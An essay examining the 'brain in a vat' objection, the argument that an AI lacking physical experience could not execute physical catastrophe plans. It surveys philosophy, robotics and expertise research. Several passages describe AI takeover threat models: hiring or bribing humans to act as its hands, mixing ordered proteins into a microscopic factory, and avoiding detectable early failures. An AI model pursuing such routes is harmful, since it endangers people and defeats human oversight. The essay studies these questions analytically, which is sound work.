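# The "brain in a vat" objection: whether an AI without physical experience could learn to act in the world

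## The objection, and the claims it contains

The "brain in a vat" objection is an argument in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. An AI running as software on a server may have no physical experience, meaning feedback from acting on the world through a body or machine and sensing the result. Physical plans tend to go wrong when people without such experience carry them out. According to the objection, an AI without it could not carry out physical plans reliably, however well it reasoned, and so could not cause a physical catastrophe by its own efforts. The objection is aimed at scenarios in which an AI in a data centre uses reasoning alone to start a pandemic or set up an arms factory. Someone who accepts it can still worry about hacking, propaganda or criminals who use AI as an adviser.

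Someone who has read everything published about arc welding but has never struck an arc can recite the right current for a given thickness of steel, the angle of the electrode and the speed of travel. On a first attempt, the electrode will probably still stick to the plate or burn a hole through it. Many of the cues a welder relies on, such as the sound of a steady arc or the look of the molten pool just before it sags, are hard to describe in writing, and the hand has to respond faster than anyone can consult a rule.

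The stronger version of the objection concerns judgement rather than clumsiness, which a few weeks of practice would cure. Someone who has learned welding only from manuals cannot tell which pieces of advice matter, see from a failed weld what went wrong, or find out which manual is mistaken. Thinking harder does not help if the missing information is nowhere in the library. Now suppose that a plan needs welding, chemistry, transport and machine repair, all learned from books, and that the planner can risk few failures because people who noticed one would stop it. Human engineers get through large projects by making many small, recoverable mistakes. On this view, a planner without experience that had to get things right early would fail partway through, even if it were intelligent.

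The label comes from a different puzzle in philosophy. A brain floats in a tank while a computer feeds its nerves the signals a body would have sent, and the question is whether the brain could ever find out. The older version is Descartes's demon. *a country of geniuses in a data centre* retells it with Descartes sure that he is sitting by his bedroom fire, although a demon created him moments ago in an empty void and supplies everything he seems to see and remember. Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), added the question of whether a brain that had always been in the vat could even refer to vats. The philosophers' brain gets rich experience of a fake world, including the apparent results of its own actions. The AI in the objection has nearly the opposite problem, since its information is about the real world and mostly true, but all of it is second-hand. Only Putnam's question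 about reference is closely related to the claims discussed below.

### Where the objection appears

"Brain in a vat" is an informal label in the AI-risk debate. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the sceptics' arguments into six groups and has no entry under that name, but it lists the idea among thirteen technical objections as "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us". Related doubts had appeared in print by 2014, when Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* summarised five reasons for calm that the journalist Timothy B. Lee had given at Vox. The first was that genuine intelligence takes more than raw computing power.

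Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, the text of an October 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, states the objection more fully. He imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier and failing despite his intellect. He argued that a new AI would be in the same position, "sitting on a server somewhere, lacking agency in the world", and would have to persuade people to do things. He also argued that intelligent creatures need years of contact with the world, and that because real events unfold over seconds or longer, it is unclear how much an AI could shorten that period.

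Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked what he called "thinkism", the belief that progress requires only more intelligence. He argued that it also requires experiments, which can go no faster than the process being studied. Yampolskiy lists a similar objection, "Intelligences are only one factor in progress", among those he left for later analysis.

The bluntest form of the objection is that AI has no body. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) still gives "AI Has No Body" a heading among its six counterarguments. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey than Yampolskiy's paper of the same title, also records a developmental variant, that a machine cannot be intelligent without a body, a childhood or a culture.

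### The standard reply

The usual answer is that an AI needs no body of its own if it can reach people and machines that have one. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, a Californian research institute that works on AI safety, says, "In the modern economy, an internet connection is enough." Software can already trade shares, send email, make phone calls and rent computers, and an AI that needed to catch a cat could hire someone through an odd-jobs app. Yampolskiy adds digital currencies, internet-connected devices and DNA synthesis to the list. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) addresses the complaint that an AI is "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". He grants that lions would tear apart a lone human with no raw materials, but answers that a superintelligence would have the whole of human civilisation to work with. On the need for a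 childhood, MIRI answers that an AI could learn from pooled experience. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years has about 100,000 consultations, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of the service's data would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice.

This is a strong answer about access, but it depends on the surroundings. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, which sets out to argue for AI risk without science-fiction technology, concedes that a small data centre dropped into the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one in seventeenth-century London might be badly constrained too. The danger comes from a society where strangers can rent computing power and people deal with each other through screens, so a system without a body can pass for a person.

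The reply is weaker on experience. The fifty thousand years in MIRI's calculation are years of other people's experience. A medical record shows what the doctor did and what she wrote down afterwards, but seldom what would have happened if she had done something else. A learner with its own patients could try something else and see what happened. The size of the archive does not settle whether other people's experience can replace a learner's own, which is the point in dispute.

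The difference between having hands and knowing what will work also matters in a much-quoted scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An AI emails DNA sequences to firms that post back proteins, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix them in a beaker, and the mixture forms a microscopic factory. A sceptic can accept that the AI would find someone to do the mixing, but doubt that the mixture would work. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, raises this doubt in its full title: "Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI as versatile as a person.) In a comment thread on the newsletter Understanding AI, two readers made correct points about different claims. One pointed out that an AI could pay or persuade people "to be its hands". The other explained that the difficulty was the need for physical experiments, for example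 when designing a new rocket.

### Five claims

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a catastrophe scenario does not automatically support the whole scenario. The same warning applies to arguments against such scenarios. The objection contains at least five claims, any of which could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of test. Much of the evidence concerns language models, which are AIs that learn mainly by predicting text. Most current ones can also take images as input, write code and operate software tools.

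One claim in the objection is that words learned without a body lack meaning. They lack what is technically called grounding, the link between a symbol, such as a word, and the thing it stands for. A child learns "heavy" partly by lifting things, while a language model learns it only from other words and, more recently, pictures. If the claim is true in a way that matters for action, a model should do well on subjects people often write about but fail when the answer depends on how an unfamiliar object would tip, bend or spill. Correct answers about arrangements that nobody has described before would be evidence against the claim. A purely philosophical version holds that the words lack meaning no matter how well the system performs. That version may be correct, but it predicts no failures, so it has no bearing on what an AI could do.

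**Unwritten knowledge.** The know-how that a physical plan needs is often tacit, meaning that practitioners have it but have not written it down, or cannot. A laboratory trick that nobody bothered to publish can still reach an AI through a video, an interview or a forum post, but the feel of a joint about to seize may be impossible to put into words. The claim gains support when capable people follow complete written instructions and keep failing until they work beside someone who has done the job. It loses support when beginners with only written advice get close to the results of trained staff. An experiment can measure how much written advice helps by giving it to one of two groups of similar beginners.

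**Motor practice.** Skilled movement may require physical practice. In robotics, a policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. The claim is that no good policy can be learned without practice on a physical machine. A policy that worked the first time it controlled a real robot would be direct evidence against this. Policies that did well in simulation, fell over on hardware and improved only with hours of practice on the hardware would be evidence for it. Even if the claim is true, it matters only where the AI moves something itself, and not where it hires someone who already has the skill, such as a welder.

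**Correction of errors.** Every plan meets surprises, and perhaps only experience teaches a planner to notice them and respond well. Engineers distinguish open-loop control, where the whole sequence of actions is fixed in advance, from closed-loop control, where each action is corrected by what was sensed after the last one. Walking across a dark room from memory is open-loop, and walking across it with the light on is closed-loop. A camera is enough to close the loop mechanically, but the sceptic argues that a newcomer may see the evidence of failure and misread it. One can test this by disturbing a task halfway through, for example by moving a cup or swapping a bottle, and watching whether the system recovers or repeats the failed step and reports success. Nintil's definition of AGI assumes much of what a sceptic would want to see demonstrated. For the sake of its argument, Nintil defines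 an AGI as an agent with a far more accurate picture of the world than a human has, at least in the areas that matter for a contest over resources.

One claim in the objection is that a plan may depend on facts nobody knows yet, which have to be discovered by experiment. This is the only one of the claims in which having a body hardly matters, because an experienced human chemist can't look up an unknown reaction rate either, and someone has to measure it. The relevant evidence is how often calculations from existing data correctly predict a new result before anyone checks. In the passage that *Contra EY* quotes, Yudkowsky remarks that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that one hears less of this since AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts their shapes. This is a fair point, but protein folding is a single problem, and AlphaFold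 learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

Hiring people answers some of these claims better than others. It removes almost all of the AI's need for motor practice. It supplies unwritten knowledge only if the people hired happen to have the right kind, and it helps with errors only if they notice and report them, which is harder for workers who do not know what the job is for. Experiments take about as long no matter who carries them out.

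### What to ask of a test

A video of a robot tidying a kitchen on a language model's instructions may not refute the whole objection, even though it appears to.

The film's value as evidence depends on what the developers trained the system on. If they used thousands of hours of recordings from people steering robots, the system has learned from a great deal of physical experience, although it was somebody else's. The film would then show that such recordings are useful, but it would be little evidence about a system that had learned from text alone. To draw conclusions about such a system, one needs to know what was in the training data and, preferably, how performance changes when the developers leave out the robot recordings.

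The control interface also matters. This is the level at which a model commands a robot, from motor forces up to instructions such as "walk forward". If the model in the film only produces phrases like "pick up the sponge", a separate policy, perhaps one with long practice, does the reaching and gripping. Success would then be evidence about planning and correcting errors, but almost none about motor practice. It would be far more striking if a model cleared the table by setting the force at each joint.

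A person may do the physical work instead. An experienced technician who reads "heat gently until it dissolves" will choose a sensible temperature and correct a wrong quantity without telling anyone, so the written protocol gets credit for the technician's skill. A beginner will follow the instructions as written. The same instructions can therefore succeed with one reader and fail with another, and a report that doesn't say who carried them out omits an important part of the experiment. It also matters whether someone reset the task after each failure, for example by putting the cup back after a spill.

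The last item is the success rate, together with the number of attempts. Nine successes in ten tries is compatible, by the usual 95 per cent interval, with a true rate anywhere from about 55 to over 99 per cent. A film of one success gives no rate. How high the rate has to be depends on the plan. One success in ten may be plenty for someone who can fail in private and start again, but far too few if the first failure reveals the plan.

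## Deciding whether skill requires a body at all

Some sceptics hold that skill requires a body in principle, and that no amount of text, video or computing power could replace one. If they are right, counting a system's successes and failures is of little use, because a system without a body will lack real skill whatever its developers train it on. These sceptics usually cite Hubert Dreyfus, Stevan Harnad, Rodney Brooks or Hans Moravec. All four were mostly responding to programs that applied hand-written rules to symbols, as most AI programs did when they developed their arguments. Their conclusions differ, and some are much weaker than the claim that skill needs a body.

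### Skill that follows no rules

Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, started with how people acquire skills. An instructor tells a learner driver to change gear at a certain speed, and the learner watches the dial. An experienced driver hears the engine labouring, feels the hill and changes gear in the middle of a conversation. Dreyfus called this fluent response skilled coping. He argued that experts respond to the whole situation rather than following the instructor's rule faster and unconsciously. In his view, the rules they offer when pressed are mostly beginners' rules that they no longer use.

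The argument against AI has two premises: that expert skill does not consist in applying rules to separate facts, and that applying rules to separate facts is all a computer program can do. If both are true, no program can have expert skill. On this account, the body explains how people manage without rules. A creature that gets tired and whose knees bend the right way sees a chair as something to sit on. Much of what matters in a room therefore stands out to it before it starts reasoning.

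The weak point is the premise about computers. A neural network does run on rules, but they are rules of arithmetic, and nobody writes a rule for when to change gear. Training adjusts the network's numbers little by little until its outputs fit the examples. The result may be a skill that no one can state as a list of instructions, which is close to what Dreyfus said about experts.

Dreyfus anticipated this reply. Writing with his brother Stuart in 1988, he accepted that networks might avoid the problem with rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do. They argued that a network learning from its own experience would pick out the similarities that people see only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. The brothers made an exception for networks whose trainers specify the associations. A language model falls somewhere in between, since nobody specifies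 its associations one by one, but people with bodies wrote its training text and recorded in it what they found similar or worth mentioning. If this version of the argument is right, models without bodies should generalise strangely in unfamiliar physical situations, even if they do well in familiar ones.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, also attribute to Dreyfus the claim that the real world contains more information than symbols can convey. They answer with the sampling theorem, which states that a continuous signal can be rebuilt exactly from separate measurements taken at more than twice its highest frequency. Human eyes and ears also have limits, beyond which a finer recording makes no difference. This answers the worry that digital signals are too coarse, but it doesn't address signals that nobody recorded, such as the forces on a welder's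 wrist.

### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. He compares a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner could look up words forever without finding out that one of them stands for horses.

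Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. A purely symbolic system handles symbols by their shapes, and the shapes are arbitrary.
2. Definitions connect symbols only with other symbols.
3. A symbol has a meaning of its own for a system only if something connects it with the thing it stands for.
4. So the symbols in a purely symbolic system have no meaning except what its readers give them.

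Harnad thought the problem could be solved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution. Objects affect the senses and leave something like a copy, the system reduces these copies to the features that separate one category from another, and names attach to the categories. Once a basic set of names is connected to the senses in this way, the system can combine them to build the others. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is, and then pick one out at first sight.

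The solution therefore requires contact with the world only for a basic vocabulary. Harnad and several co-authors later worked this out with graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which each word is linked to the words it helps define. Because the definitions are circular, nobody can learn the whole dictionary from definitions alone. Someone who already knows a smaller set of words, the "grounding kernel", can learn the rest from definitions. Humans can get the meanings in that set through sensing and moving, or be born with them. The second possibility matters here because an inborn meaning does not come from a person's own experience.

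Harnad criticised purely symbolic systems, whereas language models represent each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and training makes the lists for words used in similar contexts more alike. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that a similar problem arises, since the numbers come from text alone. They distinguish five senses of grounding and argue that the relevant one is reference, which concerns whether an internal state is about something in the world. In their view, some text-only models can have it, particularly those that developers adjust using people's ratings of the answers. The raters know the world and their judgements change the model, so there is a causal route from the world to the model's internal states. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that adding pictures is not sufficient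 either.

According to Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad argued in 2024 that training on pictures only replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image dictionary, whose images are also statistical codes. But a robot's camera also produces numbers, so if encoding is the problem, a robot body would not obviously solve it. Anyone who thinks it would has to explain what acting on an object adds to seeing it.

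This dispute is less useful for judging physical plans than it seems, because referring to something requires much less than skill with it does. Someone can use the word "arsenic" to refer to arsenic without knowing how to handle it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that grounded internal states are unlikely to be enough for knowledge or agency. Bakshi, on the other side, maintains that systems relying on statistical associations fail systematically when a task requires reference to real states of the world. That claim is about performance, so it can be tested, including by comparing language models with people blind from birth.

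### Starting with the robot

Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that AI researchers were building the reasoning first and expecting to attach eyes and limbs later. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots with no central reasoner and no central picture of the world. Each robot has several layers that run at the same time, each connecting sensing directly to action. One layer might keep the robot from hitting furniture while another makes it wander. The robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision.

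Brooks argued partly from evolution, as Jordanous (2020) explains in a retrospective on the paper. Animals could perceive and move long before any could reason abstractly, which suggested to him that perception and movement are the larger part of the problem. His robots also coped with real offices without an internal model. From both observations, he concluded that researchers should build complete creatures in the real world from the start and add abilities gradually.

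Brooks's advice is about how to do research. A robot that gets around an office without a model of it does not prove that a system with a good model, learned some other way, would fail there. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni agrees that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but argues that the environments don't have to be physical. Researchers can use an operating system or a database instead, where experiments take less money and effort. For intelligence in general, his reply seems right to the extent that software can give an agent real consequences to learn from. It does not help much with learning to handle cups or climb stairs, because a file system gives no feedback about friction.

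Brooks's robots could manage with very little stored knowledge because they kept sensing the world and reacting to it. This is closed-loop control, and it lets good sensors make up for a poor model. An open-loop planner has to get much more right in advance. Brooks was still arguing for the importance of physical feedback in a 2025 essay on robot hands.

### Why moving is harder than chess

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that computers could already play board games and do well on intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This reversal of what people find easy and hard is now called Moravec's paradox.

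Moravec's explanation was that evolution has selected human brains for perception and movement over an enormously long period, while abstract reasoning is a recent addition. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) gives rough figures of hundreds of millions of years for visual perception and hundreds of thousands for abilities more specific to humans. Moravec also assumed that long selection makes a skill efficient and unconscious, so people badly underestimate what it involves. On this account, engineers should find it harder to build a machine that climbs stairs than one that proves theorems.

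The conclusion is about difficulty, and a machine may still be able to learn a difficult skill without practising on hardware. The evolutionary account even counts against a strict version of the objection, because it shows that an animal can have a physical skill without learning it through its own experience. A foal stands and walks within hours of birth, after hardly any practice. Pothos and Widdows similarly attribute pigeons' ability to find their way home over more than 100 kilometres to the species, not the individual bird.

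A sceptic can fairly answer that inherited skill still came from physical experience. Countless ancestors fell over, and natural selection kept the nervous systems that did better. The open question is what could replace that experience for an AI. Recordings of people and robots might, and so might simulated bodies that fall over millions of times, but Moravec's argument doesn't show how well either works.

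### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan, at the University of Southern California, try to separate the need for grounding from the need for a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols, and embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. They count anything that keeps sensing and acting in an environment as an agent, even if the environment consists entirely of data. They define intelligence as the ability to have motivation, predict signals, understand causes and learn from experience.

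Prediction does not require grounding, they argue, since language models predict text very well from its statistics, but the other abilities do. An agent with a goal has to rank some states of its environment above others, and it cannot rank symbols that stand for nothing. To learn what causes what, it must act and see what changes. Learning from experience requires both abilities, because the agent must tell better results from worse and keep a record of what led to them. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this, as it does for programs that master chess and Go by playing. On this argument, intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

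Their example is a language model with software tools that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It finds online work, sells small programs and compares the returns on different methods. A cooperative human transfers money and helps the model use websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

The argument holds if one accepts its definitions, but it depends heavily on them. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as mastery of the agent's own environment, so an agent that lives online is no less intelligent for not knowing how a full bucket swings when someone carries it. That knowledge does matter to someone worried about physical plans. Ma and Narayanan are much more cautious about physical intuition. In the appendix, they cite systems that learned about gravity from visual material alone, and maintain that with enough data and computing power a system could learn physical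 intuition without a body. They also concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way".

In practice, this concession supports much of the sceptic's objection, because a method that requires more data than anyone could collect is no use to an AI that exists today. But Ma and Narayanan don't measure how inefficient learning without a body is, so their concession is an educated guess.

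Their account of causes is also relevant to MIRI's calculation about fifty thousand years of medical practice. They hold that a program which only manipulates symbols, and never acts, can imitate patterns but cannot generalise beyond its training. If so, a bigger archive would not enable it to generalise. Language models that run code and read the error messages do get feedback on their actions, though the feedback is about software.

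Bakshi, writing in July 2026, gives more weight to having a body. The paper, written from an Indian law firm, lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence and examines six at length, including embodiment. Part of the case comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients who could still reason logically but made poor decisions after losing access to signals from their own bodies. Another part concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. These models learn from recordings of real robots, but Bakshi objects that they take most of their concepts from text and web images first and add movement afterwards, the reverse of the order in children.

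Neither point shows that skill requires a body. Damasio's patients show how human brains make decisions, but a system built differently may not depend on the same signals. The order in which children learn would matter for a robot only if reversing it made the robot worse at its job. Bakshi admits that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot reach general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". Bakshi settles for the view that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. Bakshi also predicts that, within one generation of models, no single advance will bring proportional gains on tasks that depend on a body and tasks that do not. A model that improved equally on both, with the same weights and no special training for the tasks, would count against this prediction.

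Pothos and Widdows take a similar position. They list embodiment among four elements of intelligence, because a body creates needs and provides facts to check beliefs against. Yet they say that the general notion of intelligence should not be tied to a particular kind of body, and should allow for agents that have no body.

### What follows if a robot body is needed

The writer Venkatesh Rao and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed about what would follow if all these replies failed and a powerful AI did need a body.

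Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, accepts ordinary engineering fears about AI, such as faulty car software or drones that kill more efficiently, but argues that the fear of a superintelligence with its own intentions is confused. He argues that the idea of such a thing makes sense only if there is something it is like to be it, as there is something it is like to be a bat. That requires a coherent experience of a world. An infant can arrive at one because it has a location, a boundary and a body, and its senses show it a real world with near and far things. The contents of the internet are a "random junk-heap" by comparison. He concludes that there is nothing it is like to be a model trained on them, and that calling a future version superintelligent is like calling a shade of blue superintelligent.

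Near the end, Rao allows that putting the AI in a robot body, or structuring its training in some other way, would be much more promising. Byrnes granted, for the sake of argument, that a powerful agent must learn through a robot body, but replied that people can train AIs that way, and sooner or later will if it is the only route to such an agent. In questions that a reader copied into the comments under the essay, he asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it would not want to harm humanity, or that it would be unable to. Byrnes rejected all three. On ability, he argued that people will eventually be able to run the equivalent of a brilliant human mind a hundred times faster and copy it at will. Rao compares the chance of reaching a real problem by this route with the chance of discovering that ghosts are real, but this comparison only expresses disbelief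 and does not identify an obstacle to building such an AI.

Byrnes is right that the lack of a body is not a permanent barrier. If an AI needs a body to learn physical skills, developers can provide that experience, and they may not have to do so often. Each human welder has to learn to weld, but developers can copy a trained network to any number of machines, so physical experience gained once could serve every copy, at least on similar hardware.

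His reply also concedes that an AI trained in a robot body has physical experience, so it is no longer the system the objection describes. The reply gives no reason to think that a model trained on text could carry out the same plan. This difference matters when assessing a particular AI. Robots cost money and take time to run, and if they were necessary, a developer who had never used them or their recordings would not yet have a dangerous system of this kind.

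### Understanding and competence

Rao's argument concerns experience and Harnad's concerns meaning, but a catastrophe depends on whether an AI's actions work. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room illustrates the difference. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for arranging the characters to produce answers that a Chinese speaker would accept. Searle concluded that producing the right output is not the same as understanding. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) says that the man has no chance of learning Chinese this way.

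Believers in embodiment sometimes suggest putting the computer inside a robot. Searle rejected that too. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) reports his reply that the computer in the robot is still in the position of the man in the room, with more symbols coming in. Searle's argument therefore can't be used to show that a body would supply understanding.

Searle also stipulates that the room is perfectly competent. If someone passes in a question about a broken pump, the answer will get the pump working, whether or not the man inside understands the question. But the story gives no evidence that anyone could write such a rulebook, or that a machine could learn one from text, so it doesn't help decide whether competence is possible without a body.

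The risk argument requires a system competent enough to choose actions that bring about a physical result, even when conditions change, but the system does not need to have subjective experience. Rao's own list of ordinary fears includes trading algorithms that lose billions, and those losses would be just as large if the algorithms had no subjective experience.

People also use "understanding" to mean something that shows up in performance. Bakshi cites 2025 work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "Potemkin understanding", in which a model passes a test on a concept's definition but has an incoherent grasp of the concept. A lack of understanding in this sense is a lack of competence, and it matters a great deal for physical plans, because a planner might define torque correctly and still recommend a setting that shears the bolt.

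## Checking what can be learned from text, pictures and conversation

Researchers cannot raise a person on text alone, but they can study people who have lacked one kind of experience since birth, or who know a trade only from talking to those who practise it. If these people can judge and discuss what they have not experienced as well as those who have, language conveys more about the physical world than the objection implies. Researchers can give language models similar tests, although the models lack every kind of bodily experience.

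### Passing for an expert

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialist's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as a specialist would. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time talking with practitioners. In *Expertise revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans also propose a "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that someone who has only talked about a practice can, in principle, become so fluent that no test using language alone would reveal that they had never done it. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

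Collins and Evans test such claims with the imitation game, a relative of the Turing test. A judge who has a particular ability sends written questions to two hidden people, one who shares the ability and one who is pretending to. In the first experiments, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and people without perfect pitch pretended they could name a note on hearing it. Collins and Evans expected only the colour-blind pretenders to succeed, because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, while few people spend much time listening to those with perfect pitch describe what they hear.

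Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) recounts that judges could not pick out colour-blind people by talking to them about colour, but could identify people who only pretended to have perfect pitch. The published report, *Experiments with interactional expertise*, concludes that people well versed in a group's language are indistinguishable from its full members, while others can be identified. The perfect-pitch result matters because it shows that the test can detect pretenders.

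In a later game, blind people were better at posing as sighted than sighted people were at posing as blind, presumably because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) criticise the statistical analysis of that game for treating answers as independent when some participants had played several roles. In their own version, eight people who had been blind or nearly blind since early childhood and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once posing as the other group. New judges then read the descriptions one at a time. Arsal and colleagues also found evidence that people can pick up tacit knowledge by spending time with a group, though they did not test whether participants could use that knowledge to cross a street.

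Collins himself was the most famous pretender. He had spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space from violent events such as colliding black holes. Jim Giles reported in *Nature* in 2006 that Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell from the answers which of them was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

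The rules helped him. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the organisers barred mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World reviewer objected to the ban on mathematics and asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also criticised Collins and Evans for generalising from a single case.

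An argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, is better evidence of what Collins had learned. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary level of noise, so the four-kilometre detectors only needed the extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the instrument. It had not, and the big detectors would need it. Barish agreed with Collins that the new arrangement could bring new noise, though he considered such noise an engineering problem. In his published commentary, Collins challenges readers to work out his question before they see it. He warns that a clear explanation can leave people feeling that they understand a subject when they don't.

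Collins found a weak point in an engineering plan though he had never built a detector. That ability would be useful to an AI that plans physical work. But when he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he got into a dispute with the physicists, and he and Evans call the attempt futile.

*Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020) argues that an outsider who is fluent in a field's language can make practical judgements as good as a practitioner's, as technical managers do when they run projects whose physical work they could not do themselves. If Collins is right, an AI that directs skilled people needs much less physical experience than one that does the work. But managers are weaker evidence than he suggests, because most of them have done related work. The *Physics World* reviewer makes a similar point about refereeing, for which he would trust a physicist from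 another field over a sociologist who could pass the imitation game. Collins agrees with the sceptics that people cannot learn to do physical work, such as riding a bicycle, just by talking about it.

Language models can now take a version of Collins's test. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), experts marked answers to questions about gravitational waves out of ten. ChatGPT 5.1 received marks from six to nine on whether the waves exist and whether anyone has detected them, while a model whose makers had told it to rely on ten fringe papers received ones and twos. This shows that a fluent, confident answer can be only as good as the documents behind it, though it does not prove that a model would make the same mistakes without such instructions. Collins and Evans suspect that people who know only the language of a practice would drift into error if they lost touch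 with practitioners, and an AI working from untested manuals might do the same.

### Why some know-how stays unsaid

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. Polanyi's explanation was that skilled people rely on the details while attending to the whole. A pianist relies on her finger movements while she listens to the phrase, and she may stumble if she turns her attention to her fingers. The movements help her only while she isn't concentrating on them, so a list of them would not give a beginner her skill.

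In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out a rule for balancing on a bicycle. For a given angle of lean, the rider should steer into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it doesn't help someone about to fall, because there is no time to calculate.

Polanyi's argument is about what one person can put into words and what another can do with those words. A computer can evaluate his formula hundreds of times a second, and a neural network doesn't need a stated rule, as noted in the reply to Dreyfus. His account therefore predicts that an AI would have trouble learning a skill from written instructions alone, but much less trouble if it had recordings of the skill itself.

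Collins later divided tacit knowledge into several kinds, including relational and somatic. Commoncog, a blog about expertise, explains that relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but that doing so is often more trouble than it is worth when colleagues can talk. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body learns by practice, such as how to throw a curveball, and more conversation would not supply it.

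### Knowing about what one has never seen or done

The imitation games measure whether people sound right. Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has tested what people born blind know about how things look. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes how Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues studied 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. The blind participants were less likely to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, would probably share a colour, while two cars might well not, and they gave similar reasons. They reasoned in the same way about objects the researchers had made up, so the blind participants cannot simply have memorised the answers.

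Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny had found something similar in 2019 when they asked 20 people born blind, and two groups of sighted people, to sort and rank animals by appearance. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially about size, shape and skin texture. They disagreed most about colour, although sighted people find an animal's colour easier to put into words than its shape or texture. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to agree with sighted people more about colour than about shape or texture. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

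Inference leaves gaps in what blind people know. In a summary of this work, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows. It also describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them. People can state a fact correctly when asked and still not use it, much as models do in "Potemkin understanding".

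Brain scans suggest that blind people sometimes use different brain areas to reach similar judgements. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that when people judged how alike two colours are, the similarities showed up in the visual cortex of sighted participants and in language-related areas of blind ones. But for words about animals and words about light, such as "flash" and "sparkle", *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports few large differences between blind and sighted people anywhere in the cortex. Some associations are weaker without sight. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who went blind early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

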